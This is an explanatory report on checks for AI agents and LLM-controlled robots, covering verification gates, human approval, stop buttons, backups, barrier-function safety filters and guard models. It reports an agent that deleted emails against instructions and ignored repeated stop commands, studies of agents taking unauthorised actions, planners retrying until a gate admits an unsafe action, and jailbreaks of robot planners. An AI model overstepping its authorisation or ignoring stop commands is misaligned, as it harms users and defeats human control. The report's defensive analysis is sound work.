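Suppose that all three claims behind an invoice payment are false and that each checker wrongly certifies 0.2% of false claims. The probability of a gap in the schema is 0.1%, and that of a fault in the software is 0.05%. Then:

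pass probability ≤ 0.1% + 0.05% + (3 × 0.2%) = 0.75%

If only the account number is wrong, the limit is 0.1% + 0.05% + 0.2% = 0.35%. The same limit holds when all three claims are false. The gate requires a certificate for every claim, so all three checkers would have to fail, which can't be more likely than any one of them failing. The published bound is therefore correct but looser than necessary.

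The looser figure is good enough for many purposes. If 2% of proposed payments contain an error and at most 0.75% of those pass the check, no more than 1.5 in every 10,000 proposed payments will be wrong and go through. At $5,000 per mistake, the average loss per proposed payment falls from $100 to at most 75 cents.

These percentages are illustrative, and a firm has to measure its own. It should test checkers on cases the model got wrong, because a smudged scan can mislead both the model and the checker. Suppose a checker reads the same scan as the model and certifies 10% of the amounts the model misread. The limit for a wrong amount is then 10.15%, even if the checker is right about 99.8% of all invoices. A checker that compares the amount with the purchase order avoids this problem, unless the order is also wrong.

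Adding a second checker helps most when the two fail independently. If two independent checkers each wrongly approve 1% of false claims, both will approve only 0.01% of them. But when Zhang and colleagues attacked two unprotected checkers together, all 100 attacks succeeded.

### Turning a written policy into a gate

NOMOS, published by Yu and colleagues in October 2026, starts from a company's written policy instead of a schema for each action. A program splits the policy into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to tools and to conditions from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules that appear in a majority of the runs. The gate then checks each action in microseconds without using a language model.

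Rules drafted by a language model can themselves be faulty. For an airline's policy, 29 of the 79 draft rules had structural defects. For a shop's policy, one draft blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that perform the login, which would have stalled every conversation. NOMOS uses ordinary code to find rules with structural defects and repair or reject them before they take effect. It can't detect when a working rule differs in meaning from the original clause. One airline rule, for example, refused cabin upgrades that the policy allows.

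Like evidence-carrying agents, NOMOS ignores the model's own claims. Its gate uses only tool results and the user's messages. But it has no separate programs to check what a page or document shows, and it can only allow or block an action. The evidence for NOMOS is stronger in one respect, because the researchers ran live agents in simulated environments instead of mostly replaying recorded plans. The researchers, who work for a company called Corners, wrote the policies for the attack tests themselves, but took the airline and shop policies from an existing benchmark.

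The share of changes that broke the rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline booking test and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop test. The gate did not significantly reduce the number of tasks completed in either test, partly because a task with a forbidden change often counted as a failure anyway.

The table shows how many harmless tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it. In some of the attack tests, checking actions reduced task completion much more.

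| Type of work | Without the gate | With the gate | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 75.0% | 70.0% | 5.0 |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% | 8.3 |
| Office email, files and calendar | 87.5% | 65.0% | 22.5 |
| Slack, a workplace messaging service | 90.5% | 14.3% | 76.2 |

The losses for travel and banking are small enough to be due to chance. The loss depends mostly on how often a legitimate task involves a person, file or web address that the agent finds by reading rather than one the user named. The gate treats such targets as suspect because attackers also supply targets through what the agent reads. For comparison, Progent, a system in which a language model writes a new set of permissions for each task, cut successful attacks on the banking agent from 46.5% to 5.6% in Yu and colleagues' own test, with a loss of 16.7 points.

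A gate can refuse more calls during harmless work than during attacks. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which a gate refused 4.6 calls per harmless episode and 2.4 per attacked episode.

The harm done by a refusal depends on whether someone can clear the held action. If a gate wrongly holds 8% of correct invoices and a clerk can clear each one for $2, the cost is about 16 cents per invoice, which is tiny compared with an average loss of $100. If nobody is available to clear held actions, a gate as strict as the one in the Slack test makes the agent nearly useless.

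## Human approval, stopping and recovery

When a gate holds an action, a person has to decide whether it goes ahead. People can read only so many requests carefully, so operators should ask them to review only actions that are hard to undo and would do serious harm if wrong.

### Which actions need a person

In the 1980s, database engineers began sorting actions by how to undo them, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the same classes to agents. An action is reversible if the old state can be restored, as when a program moves a file and can move it back. It is compensable if the old state cannot be restored but a further action can reach an acceptable one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation costs too much.

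Actions often look more reversible than they are. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a true undo: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or program responsible can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A wrong price on a public website fails the third condition if a customer has ordered at that price.

You can't tell from an action's name whether it can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved drafts and then restored the tabs. Chromium and Firefox recovered text typed in a plain box, but Safari didn't. All three lost drafts written in a rich-text editor.

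The table gives their five classes and default policies, with illustrative examples.

| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading an invoice | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Ordering goods that the shop will take back for a fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can log in to a system | Ask every time |
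| Irreversible | Emailing customer data to an outsider | Never act alone |

Within each class, the agent should act without asking if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c/L, where L is the possible loss and c is the cost of asking. For a reversible action, L is the cost of undoing it plus any damage done before someone notices. Moving a misfiled invoice back might cost $1, so a $2 check is never worthwhile. For an order with a $20 return fee, the agent should ask for the same $2 check unless it is at least 90% likely to be right.

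Requiring human approval for every irreversible action may be practical. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of about a million tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context, and nearly half of them were for software engineering. The share would be much higher for an agent that sends payments all day.

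### What an approval request should show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed the command but not what it would do. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", for example, allows any code in that script to run.

A useful request to pay an invoice would put the model's proposal beside the company's own records:

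| | Model's proposal | Company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Northgate Paper | Northgate Paper |
| Account ending | 4471 | 4417 |
| Amount | $900 | $900 on the purchase order |
| Earlier payment of this invoice | None | None found |
| Recovery if wrong | Not applicable | Only if the recipient agrees |

Ordinary code has to fill in the right-hand column. If the model wrote both columns, it could repeat the false account number and the columns would match. Where a record is missing, the request should include a note saying so, because a blank is easy to overlook.

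A gate could block this mismatch automatically. The clerk is needed for questions the records can't answer, such as whether the supplier has really changed banks. To find out, the clerk should call the number in the company's records, not the one on the invoice.

The last row is based on *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, which suggests that requests should show whether an action is recoverable and carry stronger warnings if it isn't.

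Some evidence suggests that visible signs of error help people notice faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident. Giving reviewers more text does not solve this problem, since those in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors in long records of an agent's steps.

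Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted checkpoints during a task instead of a single confirmation at the end. For an agent that rebooks flights, the useful checkpoint comes before it cancels the old ticket.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request.

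An experiment described in the same article is better evidence. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a language model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting this product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have caught fewer of the commands than engineers protecting real data would. They had nothing at risk in either the early or the late requests, so this does less to explain why their catch rate fell from 17% to 5%.

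Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the automatic reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer therefore can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. In an earlier test, the reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

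People outside the software industry also often approve actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, seven of which nobody had requested. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. Almost a third of those approvals were for a harmless call to the airport, but 12 participants let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

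Another group in Yan's study first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some may have wanted the $25 lounge pass, but an "ask me" rule still gives little protection if people usually say yes.

The formula for when to ask assumes a reviewer who is always right. If the reviewer catches only a share d of wrong actions, and approves all the correct ones, acting alone is better when:

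p > 1 − c/(d × L)

For a $5,000 payment and a $2 check, an agent should ask for approval when its probability of being right is below 0.9996, if the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, that threshold falls to about 0.997. An agent that gets one payment in 500 wrong should therefore ask an attentive clerk, but asking an inattentive one costs more than it saves. Sending the clerk fewer requests is usually the better remedy for inattention.

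In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the system sent every action for review, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of all actions. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it in people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

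Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approval than new users do. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected her email to an agent running on OpenClaw, the same software as Lobstar Wilde. She told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

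The agent began deleting emails from Yue's real inbox without approval. A screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down every process. By then, the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

According to Yue, the inbox was too large for the model's working memory, so OpenClaw compressed the conversation and left out her instruction to wait. This is plausible, but she inferred it. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't refute her explanation.

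The case looks more like a lost instruction than a hallucination, since the agent doesn't appear to have claimed that Yue had approved anything.

### Rules in prompts and rules in software

Unlike a rule enforced by software, Yue's rule existed only as text in the conversation, so it depended on the model to retain it, interpret it correctly and put it ahead of the task at every step.

For example, Yue's agent could have had a credential that only let it read mail and a tool for adding messages to a list of proposed deletions. A separate program could then have shown her the list and deleted only the messages she ticked. Even if the rule was no longer in the agent's context, the agent could not have deleted anything itself.

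The program has to tie each approval to the exact messages, or to the exact account and amount, and cancel the approval if any of these changes. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one payment and send another.

A reliable stop button must also work outside the model, because Yue's messages reached the agent only as more text to process. The button can end the agent's process or revoke its credentials, and the person watching must be able to reach it from wherever they are. Revoking credentials is often better because it also stops other agents and scheduled jobs that use them. Neither method can reverse a payment that has already been sent.

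### How often agents exceed their authority

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their users' authorisation when no software prevents it, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas of work and daily life. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing it, and one or more actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the agent may consult a programming forum but may not post there under the user's name.

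Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent program. Higher reasoning effort made almost no difference to the overall rate. In matched tasks, agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted instructions (17.6%).

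The researchers built the tasks around situations in which agents had gone wrong, so the 19.2% is not a rate for everyday use. The judge, a language model, checked only for unauthorised actions listed in advance, so the true rate on these tasks could be higher. A person who labelled 100 of the runs agreed with the judge on 97.

Agents that asked the user a question before finishing the task overstepped their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This correlation doesn't prove that requiring agents to ask more questions would make them overstep less often.

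Such overreach is a breach of permission rather than a hallucination, as was the PocketOS agent's use of a key meant for something else. An agent that posts on the forum without permission oversteps even if its answer is correct. If an agent is authorised to pay an invoice but sends the money to an invented account, it has hallucinated within its permissions. An agent can also hallucinate and exceed its permissions at once, for example by making a deletion that it falsely claims the user approved. Looking up a record corrects the invented account number, but preventing the forum post requires a limit on the agent's permissions.

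### Automatic stops

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) quotes an engineer, Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, who warns that an agent may go wrong when nobody is watching and can make one mistake worse by building on it. A spending cap stops this chain of mistakes if each step costs money. For other actions, a program can count errors instead.

Claude Code's automatic mode hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If these mistakes were independent, the chance that any three given harmless actions would all be blocked is:

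0.004³ ≈ 1 in 16 million

In practice, mistaken blocks cluster because an agent often retries a similar command, but three blocks in a row are still a good reason to stop. The limit of 20 blocks is less informative in long sessions, because an agent would reach it through mistaken blocks alone after about 5,000 harmless actions.

### Delays, backups and undo

The easiest way to make an action recoverable is often to delay its final step. A company can hold its agent's payments in a queue until the end of the day, so a clerk can remove a wrong one. Deleted files can go to a bin that a separate program empties later. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue probably had time to restore hers. A delay helps only if someone notices the error before it ends, and the agent must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the bin.

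Backups belong in a separate account whose credentials the agent can't reach, unlike PocketOS's recent backups, which were lost along with the data. Companies also need to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice an error. If an agent corrupts customer records for 30 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps backups for only 14 days, every backup contains corrupted records.

Restoring a backup can erase work done since the backup was made. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and a person then changed it. Restoring the whole file erased the person's work in all eight cases. A program that removed only the agent's edit preserved the person's work in the four cases where the changes were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both changes affected the same line, and the program left the decision to a person.

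Software can prepare a compensating action for each step of a task and run these actions in reverse order if the task fails. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that works this way. But a language model writes SagaLLM's compensating actions, so they can also contain hallucinations and should pass through a gate like any other action.

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any way to roll back an agent's changes. It also warns that an agent restarted from an earlier state may repeat an irreversible action, such as a payment. Giving each payment a unique reference lets the bank or payment program reject the duplicate.

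Good logs make recovery faster. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. If someone discovers that a customer's identity check never happened, a search can list every payment and account change that relied on it. The log should also keep each approval request as the reviewer saw it, and the agent should not be able to edit the log.

### The deleted television season

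In October 2026, the edited second season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* disappeared from a server about five weeks before its premiere. Tom's Hardware and other outlets attributed the deletion to an AI agent. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) traces that claim to unnamed sources in the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, who said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an agent access to the server.

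Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. TV4's investigation was not independent, but it is better evidence than unnamed sources. Even the original story describes only a deletion, not a false claim that led to it, so neither version contains good evidence of a hallucination.

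Nobody disputes that the backup failed. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the raw footage had survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) puts the lost work at hundreds of days, citing *Aftonbladet*. A working backup would have saved that work whether a person or an agent deleted the files. The only way to know a backup works is to restore from it, for example by copying one episode to a spare computer each week and playing it.

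### Harm that no undo can reach

Backups can't undo some kinds of harm. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget the diagnosis. A company can't replace a leaked medical history the way it can replace a leaked password. Actions that disclose such data therefore need a check before they run.

Restoring a backup can't undo an injury, and a person can't approve each movement of a robot arm that changes course many times a second. Software therefore has to check each command before it reaches the motors.

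## Safety layers between a language model and a robot's motors

A robot that is already moving keeps moving when software rejects its next command, so the software between a language model and the motors needs a safe command to send instead. In a layered design, the language model proposes a step every few seconds, and other programs check each step before the robot starts it. A simpler, verified safety filter then checks the movement commands many times a second and can always override them.

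*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers can't rely on verifying the language model itself, because robots meet situations that nobody anticipated at design time and complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. A short program that only limits speed near obstacles is much easier to verify.

### A trusted fallback controller

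A classic layered design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. It pairs a high-performing but untrusted controller with a simpler, trusted one. A monitor switches to the trusted controller when the robot gets close to danger. Engineers have since used the design in flight control and spacecraft.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this architecture to a small rover and to a pendulum kept upright on a rotating arm. The untrusted controllers were neural networks rather than language models. They ran under Linux, while the monitor and the trusted controller ran in an isolated virtual machine on the same chip. That virtual machine also handled the sensors and motors, so the monitor could still switch to the trusted controller if the neural network crashed or responded late. This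 matters for language models too, because their response times vary a lot.

The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller early enough for it to recover the system. The trusted controller can bring the pendulum upright again if it leans slightly, but no controller can once it leans past a certain angle. Engineers therefore calculate the states from which the trusted controller can recover, known as its region of attraction, and the monitor switches before the system leaves that region. For the rover, Nesti and colleagues set limits on speed and on distance from obstacles instead, because it is hard to write equations that cover every unsafe situation a vehicle might meet.

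A cautious estimate of the recoverable region makes the monitor switch more often than necessary. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this unnecessary switching on mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers and working out the region for the current context. Their robots stayed safe when the researchers injected faults.

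A drone can't simply stop in the air, so its trusted controller must be able to land it. Switching back too soon can make a robot alternate between controllers and become unstable, so the monitor should wait until the robot is well inside the safe region.

### Planners that try again

A language model whose plan is rejected usually proposes another, which can weaken a gate that makes random errors. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give the example of a gate that wrongly admits 5% of unsafe actions. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, then:

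chance of admitting an unsafe action in k attempts = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

That is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The planner doesn't need any intent to deceive the gate, only persistence.

Wan and colleagues prove that the gate can avoid this by computing the whole set of safe actions from its own observations, without input from the planner. If that set contains no unsafe action, the planner cannot get one through the gate by trying repeatedly. The developer can then replace the language model without repeating the safety argument for the gate, provided the model has no other route to the motors.

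Small risks add up over time. A gate that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. To keep the sum of their risks below 1%, the risk of each decision would have to be below about 1 in 3.6 million. A gate made of fixed rules adds no random error of its own, so the main remaining risk is that its estimate of the robot's surroundings is wrong.

### Control barrier functions

Instead of switching controllers, a safety filter can adjust the command. Many filters do this with a control barrier function, a formula h(x) that measures how far the robot's state x is from danger. The state includes everything relevant to the rule, such as position and speed. The robot is safe as long as:

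h(x) ≥ 0

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s by Mitio Nagumo, which requires that h not be falling when it reaches zero. A filter that acted only at that moment would let the robot approach at full speed and then demand an abrupt stop. The modern condition applies everywhere in the safe set. In the simple form that *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses, it is:

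dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineer chooses. When the robot is far from danger, h may fall quickly. As h shrinks, it must fall more slowly, so it can approach zero but never drop below it.

Suppose a robot on wheels has 0.8 m left before a line it must not cross, and α is 1 per second. If h is the remaining distance, the robot may approach the line at no more than 0.8 m/s. The planner's controller requests 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the side. Among all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the request:

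minimise (forward speed − 1.5)² + (sideways speed − 0.4)², with forward speed ≤ 0.8

The filtered command is 0.8 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the side. The filter has changed only the dangerous part of the command, and it would have passed a request for 0.6 m/s forwards unchanged. However, Jäger and colleagues note that filters can introduce chattering, in which the corrections flip rapidly back and forth.

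The guarantee holds only if the filter has an accurate model of how the robot moves and the motors can carry out the correction. In the example, the robot can't drop from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s instantly, so a realistic h has to account for braking.

### A stopping distance

A robot keeps moving at full speed until its sensors, software and brakes have responded, and then slows down:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

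A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 m/s², travels 0.30 m before the brakes act and another 0.56 m before it stops, or 0.86 m in total. A suitable barrier function, h, is the free distance minus the stopping distance at the current speed. If an obstacle is 0.5 m away, h is negative at 1.5 m/s, and the robot can no longer avoid a collision by braking. The stopping distance is 0.5 m at about 1.07 m/s, so the robot must have slowed to that speed or less by the time it gets this close.

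If the brakes had to wait one more second for a language model's answer, the stopping distance would grow from 0.86 m to 2.36 m.

### What a distance rule cannot catch

Suppose a laboratory robot has to hand a technician saline but picks up hydrochloric acid instead. If the arm moves slowly, keeps clear of the technician's face and grips the bottle gently, it satisfies every limit on distance, speed and force, so the filter does not intervene. The invented objects in the HEAL experiment pose the same problem, because a robot can search for a nonexistent dishwasher without hitting anything.

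*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar gap in vehicles. Existing filters mostly check for collisions, road boundaries and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. A command can pass these checks and still send the vehicle into a restricted area later, or leave it with too little budget to finish the trip. The proposed framework checks for such problems before accepting the command.

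Some safety rules that depend on what objects are can be turned into limits on where a robot may move. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier work that uses barrier functions to enforce semantic constraints on vision-language-action models. For example, once a program has identified a laptop, a filter could forbid an arm carrying a cup of water from entering the space above it. The filter can enforce this boundary exactly, but only if something has first recognised the laptop and the water.

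For the bottle, a barcode reader on the gripper would be simpler. Ordinary code could compare the barcode with the order before the arm lifts the bottle.

### Plans checked against logical rules

Many household dangers depend on when an action happens. *SAFEMIND* (2025) distinguishes rules about states (a blade must never spin while a hand is inside the machine), order (a cook must release the pressure before opening a pressure cooker) and timing (a robot may have to turn off a stove within two steps).

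Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Ordinary code can then test a plan against the rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes how to generate plans that provably satisfy them. The proof applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings, so it may not hold for the real robot if the model is inaccurate.

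Somebody still has to turn "do not harm people" into logic for a particular building on a particular day. *SAFEMIND* argues that fixed programs can't do this reliably for open-ended language, and it uses a language model as the judge of whether actions satisfy the rules. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, developed, uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary code to apply them:

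1. An engineer writes general rules in advance, such as avoiding hazardous areas, and describes what the robot can do.
2. While the robot works, it builds a map of places and objects.
3. A separate language model receives the rules and the map, but not the user's request, and writes specific rules in temporal logic. One might forbid the robot to enter a certain room.
4. Ordinary code translates the proposed plan into the same logic and steps through it. If the plan satisfies the rules, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the code replaces it with a plan that does.

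Keeping the user's request away from the model that writes the rules makes that model harder to manipulate. The rules also change as the robot explores and adds to the map. In one test, the researchers told a robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard let the robot explore at first because the map contained no people. When a person appeared on the map, RoboGuard added a rule against approaching them.

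Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard against 70 harmful requests in three kinds of simulated environment, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the robot's planner and RoboGuard's rule writer. Most tests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. With the strongest jailbreak prepared in advance, the planner produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of cases without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. When attackers could adapt to RoboGuard and see its internal state, the rate was 5.2%. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful behaviours.

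The guard also let through every safe task, but the researchers tried only ten. A guard that blocks 10% of safe tasks would still let all ten through in a single round about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

These results provide little evidence about ordinary hallucinations. When the researchers made the harmful requests without a jailbreak, the unprotected planner complied only 1.3% of the time, which left almost nothing for RoboGuard to prevent. Its method should still catch some hallucinations, such as a step that sends the robot to a room missing from the map, because such a step can't be expressed in the logic.

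The code's guarantee covers only the rules that the language model wrote. RoboGuard's failures came from missing or unsuitable rules, for instance when the model had to recognise that a hammer could also be a weapon. In one set of tests, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the share of successful attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%.

### Models that look for hazards

A guard model can judge a planned step from a camera image, without a written rule for the hazard. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plant above a power strip, where watering the plant is dangerous but moving the power strip is not. EMBGuard receives the image and the proposed action, classifies the action as risky or not, and identifies the hazard. Its two versions, with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters, are small enough to run on a single graphics card.

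Choi and colleagues trained their model on about 15,000 pairs of computer-generated images and actions, then tested it on 329 pairs with real photographs. The larger version correctly judged whether a pair was risky 54.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 58.4%. But 179 of the 329 pairs were risky, so a program that always answered "risky" would have scored 54.4%.

On a balanced sample of 40 cases, human judges were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 55.5% for GPT-5.1 and 50.5% for both versions of EMBGuard, about the same as guessing. The human result shows that the task can be done from a photograph.

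Gemini's main error was flagging harmless cases as risky, which it did for 83.3% of them. The same pattern appeared in simulated household tasks, where each guard had to judge every step of a plan. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published precision figures.

| Guard model | Risky steps caught | Safe steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 57% |
| EMBGuard, 2 billion parameters | ≈ 77% | 60% |
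| EMBGuard, 4 billion parameters | ≈ 72% | 39% |
| Qwen-3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 71% | 34% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64% | 29% |

The larger EMBGuard did about as well as a Qwen model eight times its size, which is useful for a robot with limited computing power. But it still raised too many false alarms to work unattended. If it wrongly flags 38.5% of safe steps, and these mistakes are independent, a task with five safe steps will finish without a false alarm only about 9% of the time (0.615^5). Only 22% of Gemini's warnings concerned a real risk, so a person answering them would soon learn to dismiss them.

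To be useful, a warning also has to identify the right hazard. For example, a robot that mistakes an electrical danger for a wet floor may dry the floor and then switch on the kettle. When the researchers passed the guards' warnings to a planner, it chose a suitable remedy in 90.4% of cases if both the hazard and the type of risk were correct, but in only 28.4% if both were wrong.

EMBGuard leaves collisions to other software and checks written actions such as "water the plant", not the continuous movements of a vision-language-action model. The larger version takes about 0.7 seconds per judgement, during which a robot at 1.5 m/s travels more than a metre. EMBGuard can therefore check a step before the robot starts but can't replace the safety filter. Choi and colleagues have not tested it on a physical robot.

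### Planners that ask for help

Some instructions are ambiguous. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, guessing could start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a planner that asks a question in such cases. It uses conformal prediction, which is also used by the security planner that abstains when its predictions disagree.

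KnowNo doesn't take the model's stated confidence at face value. It first measures how much confidence the model gives to correct actions, and sets the threshold accordingly:

1. The researchers collect calibration scenarios, typically 400. In each one, the language model lists four possible actions, a fifth option stands for anything not listed, and a person marks the correct choice.
2. The model gives each option a probability. The error score for a scenario is 1 minus the probability of the correct option.
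3. The scores are sorted from lowest to highest. For a success target of 85%, the cutoff q is the score at position 0.85 × 401, rounded up, which is the 341st.
4. In a new situation, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one remains, the robot acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.1, or 10%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives the plastic bowl 94%, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead.

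The guarantee is that, for a new situation drawn from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios:

probability that the correct option remains ≥ success target

The planner still meets its target when the model's probabilities are poor, because a poor model leads to a lower threshold, which makes the planner ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, the planner met its 85% target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

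Each step of a longer plan adds a chance of error, so KnowNo scores each multi-step calibration plan by its worst step, the one where the correct action got the lowest probability. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a later planner, also calibrates on the worst step of a whole mission.

Ren and colleagues tested a real robot arm that sorted toy food and could ask a person for help. They set a target success rate of 75%. In 50 trials, the robot completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. The language model dates from 2023, and a better one should need to ask less often.

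A 75% success rate may be enough for sorting toys, but it doesn't show how serious the failures are, because the method counts a dropped apple and a fire in the microwave as one failure each. Higher targets need more calibration data. A target of 99.9%, like the threshold in the invoice example, needs at least 999 scenarios. With fewer, the method has to keep every option, so the robot always asks for help. Labelling 400 multi-step scenarios took about four hours, so the data may be practical to collect for one kitchen, but not for every kitchen a robot might enter.

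The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers accurately.

### When new situations differ from the calibration set

If a planner is calibrated in a tidy test kitchen, the resulting guarantee does not cover a messy one. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal prediction to detect robot failures, lists other causes of drift from the calibration conditions, including worn hardware and changes in sensors or operator behavior. The error rate at its thresholds may then differ from the estimate, so long-running robots need recalibration.

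*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a robust version of conformal prediction whose guarantee holds as long as deployment differs from calibration by no more than a stated amount. For example, if the change can shift the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points, calibrating for 90% still guarantees 85%. It is hard to know whether the limit is right for a home that the robot has never entered.

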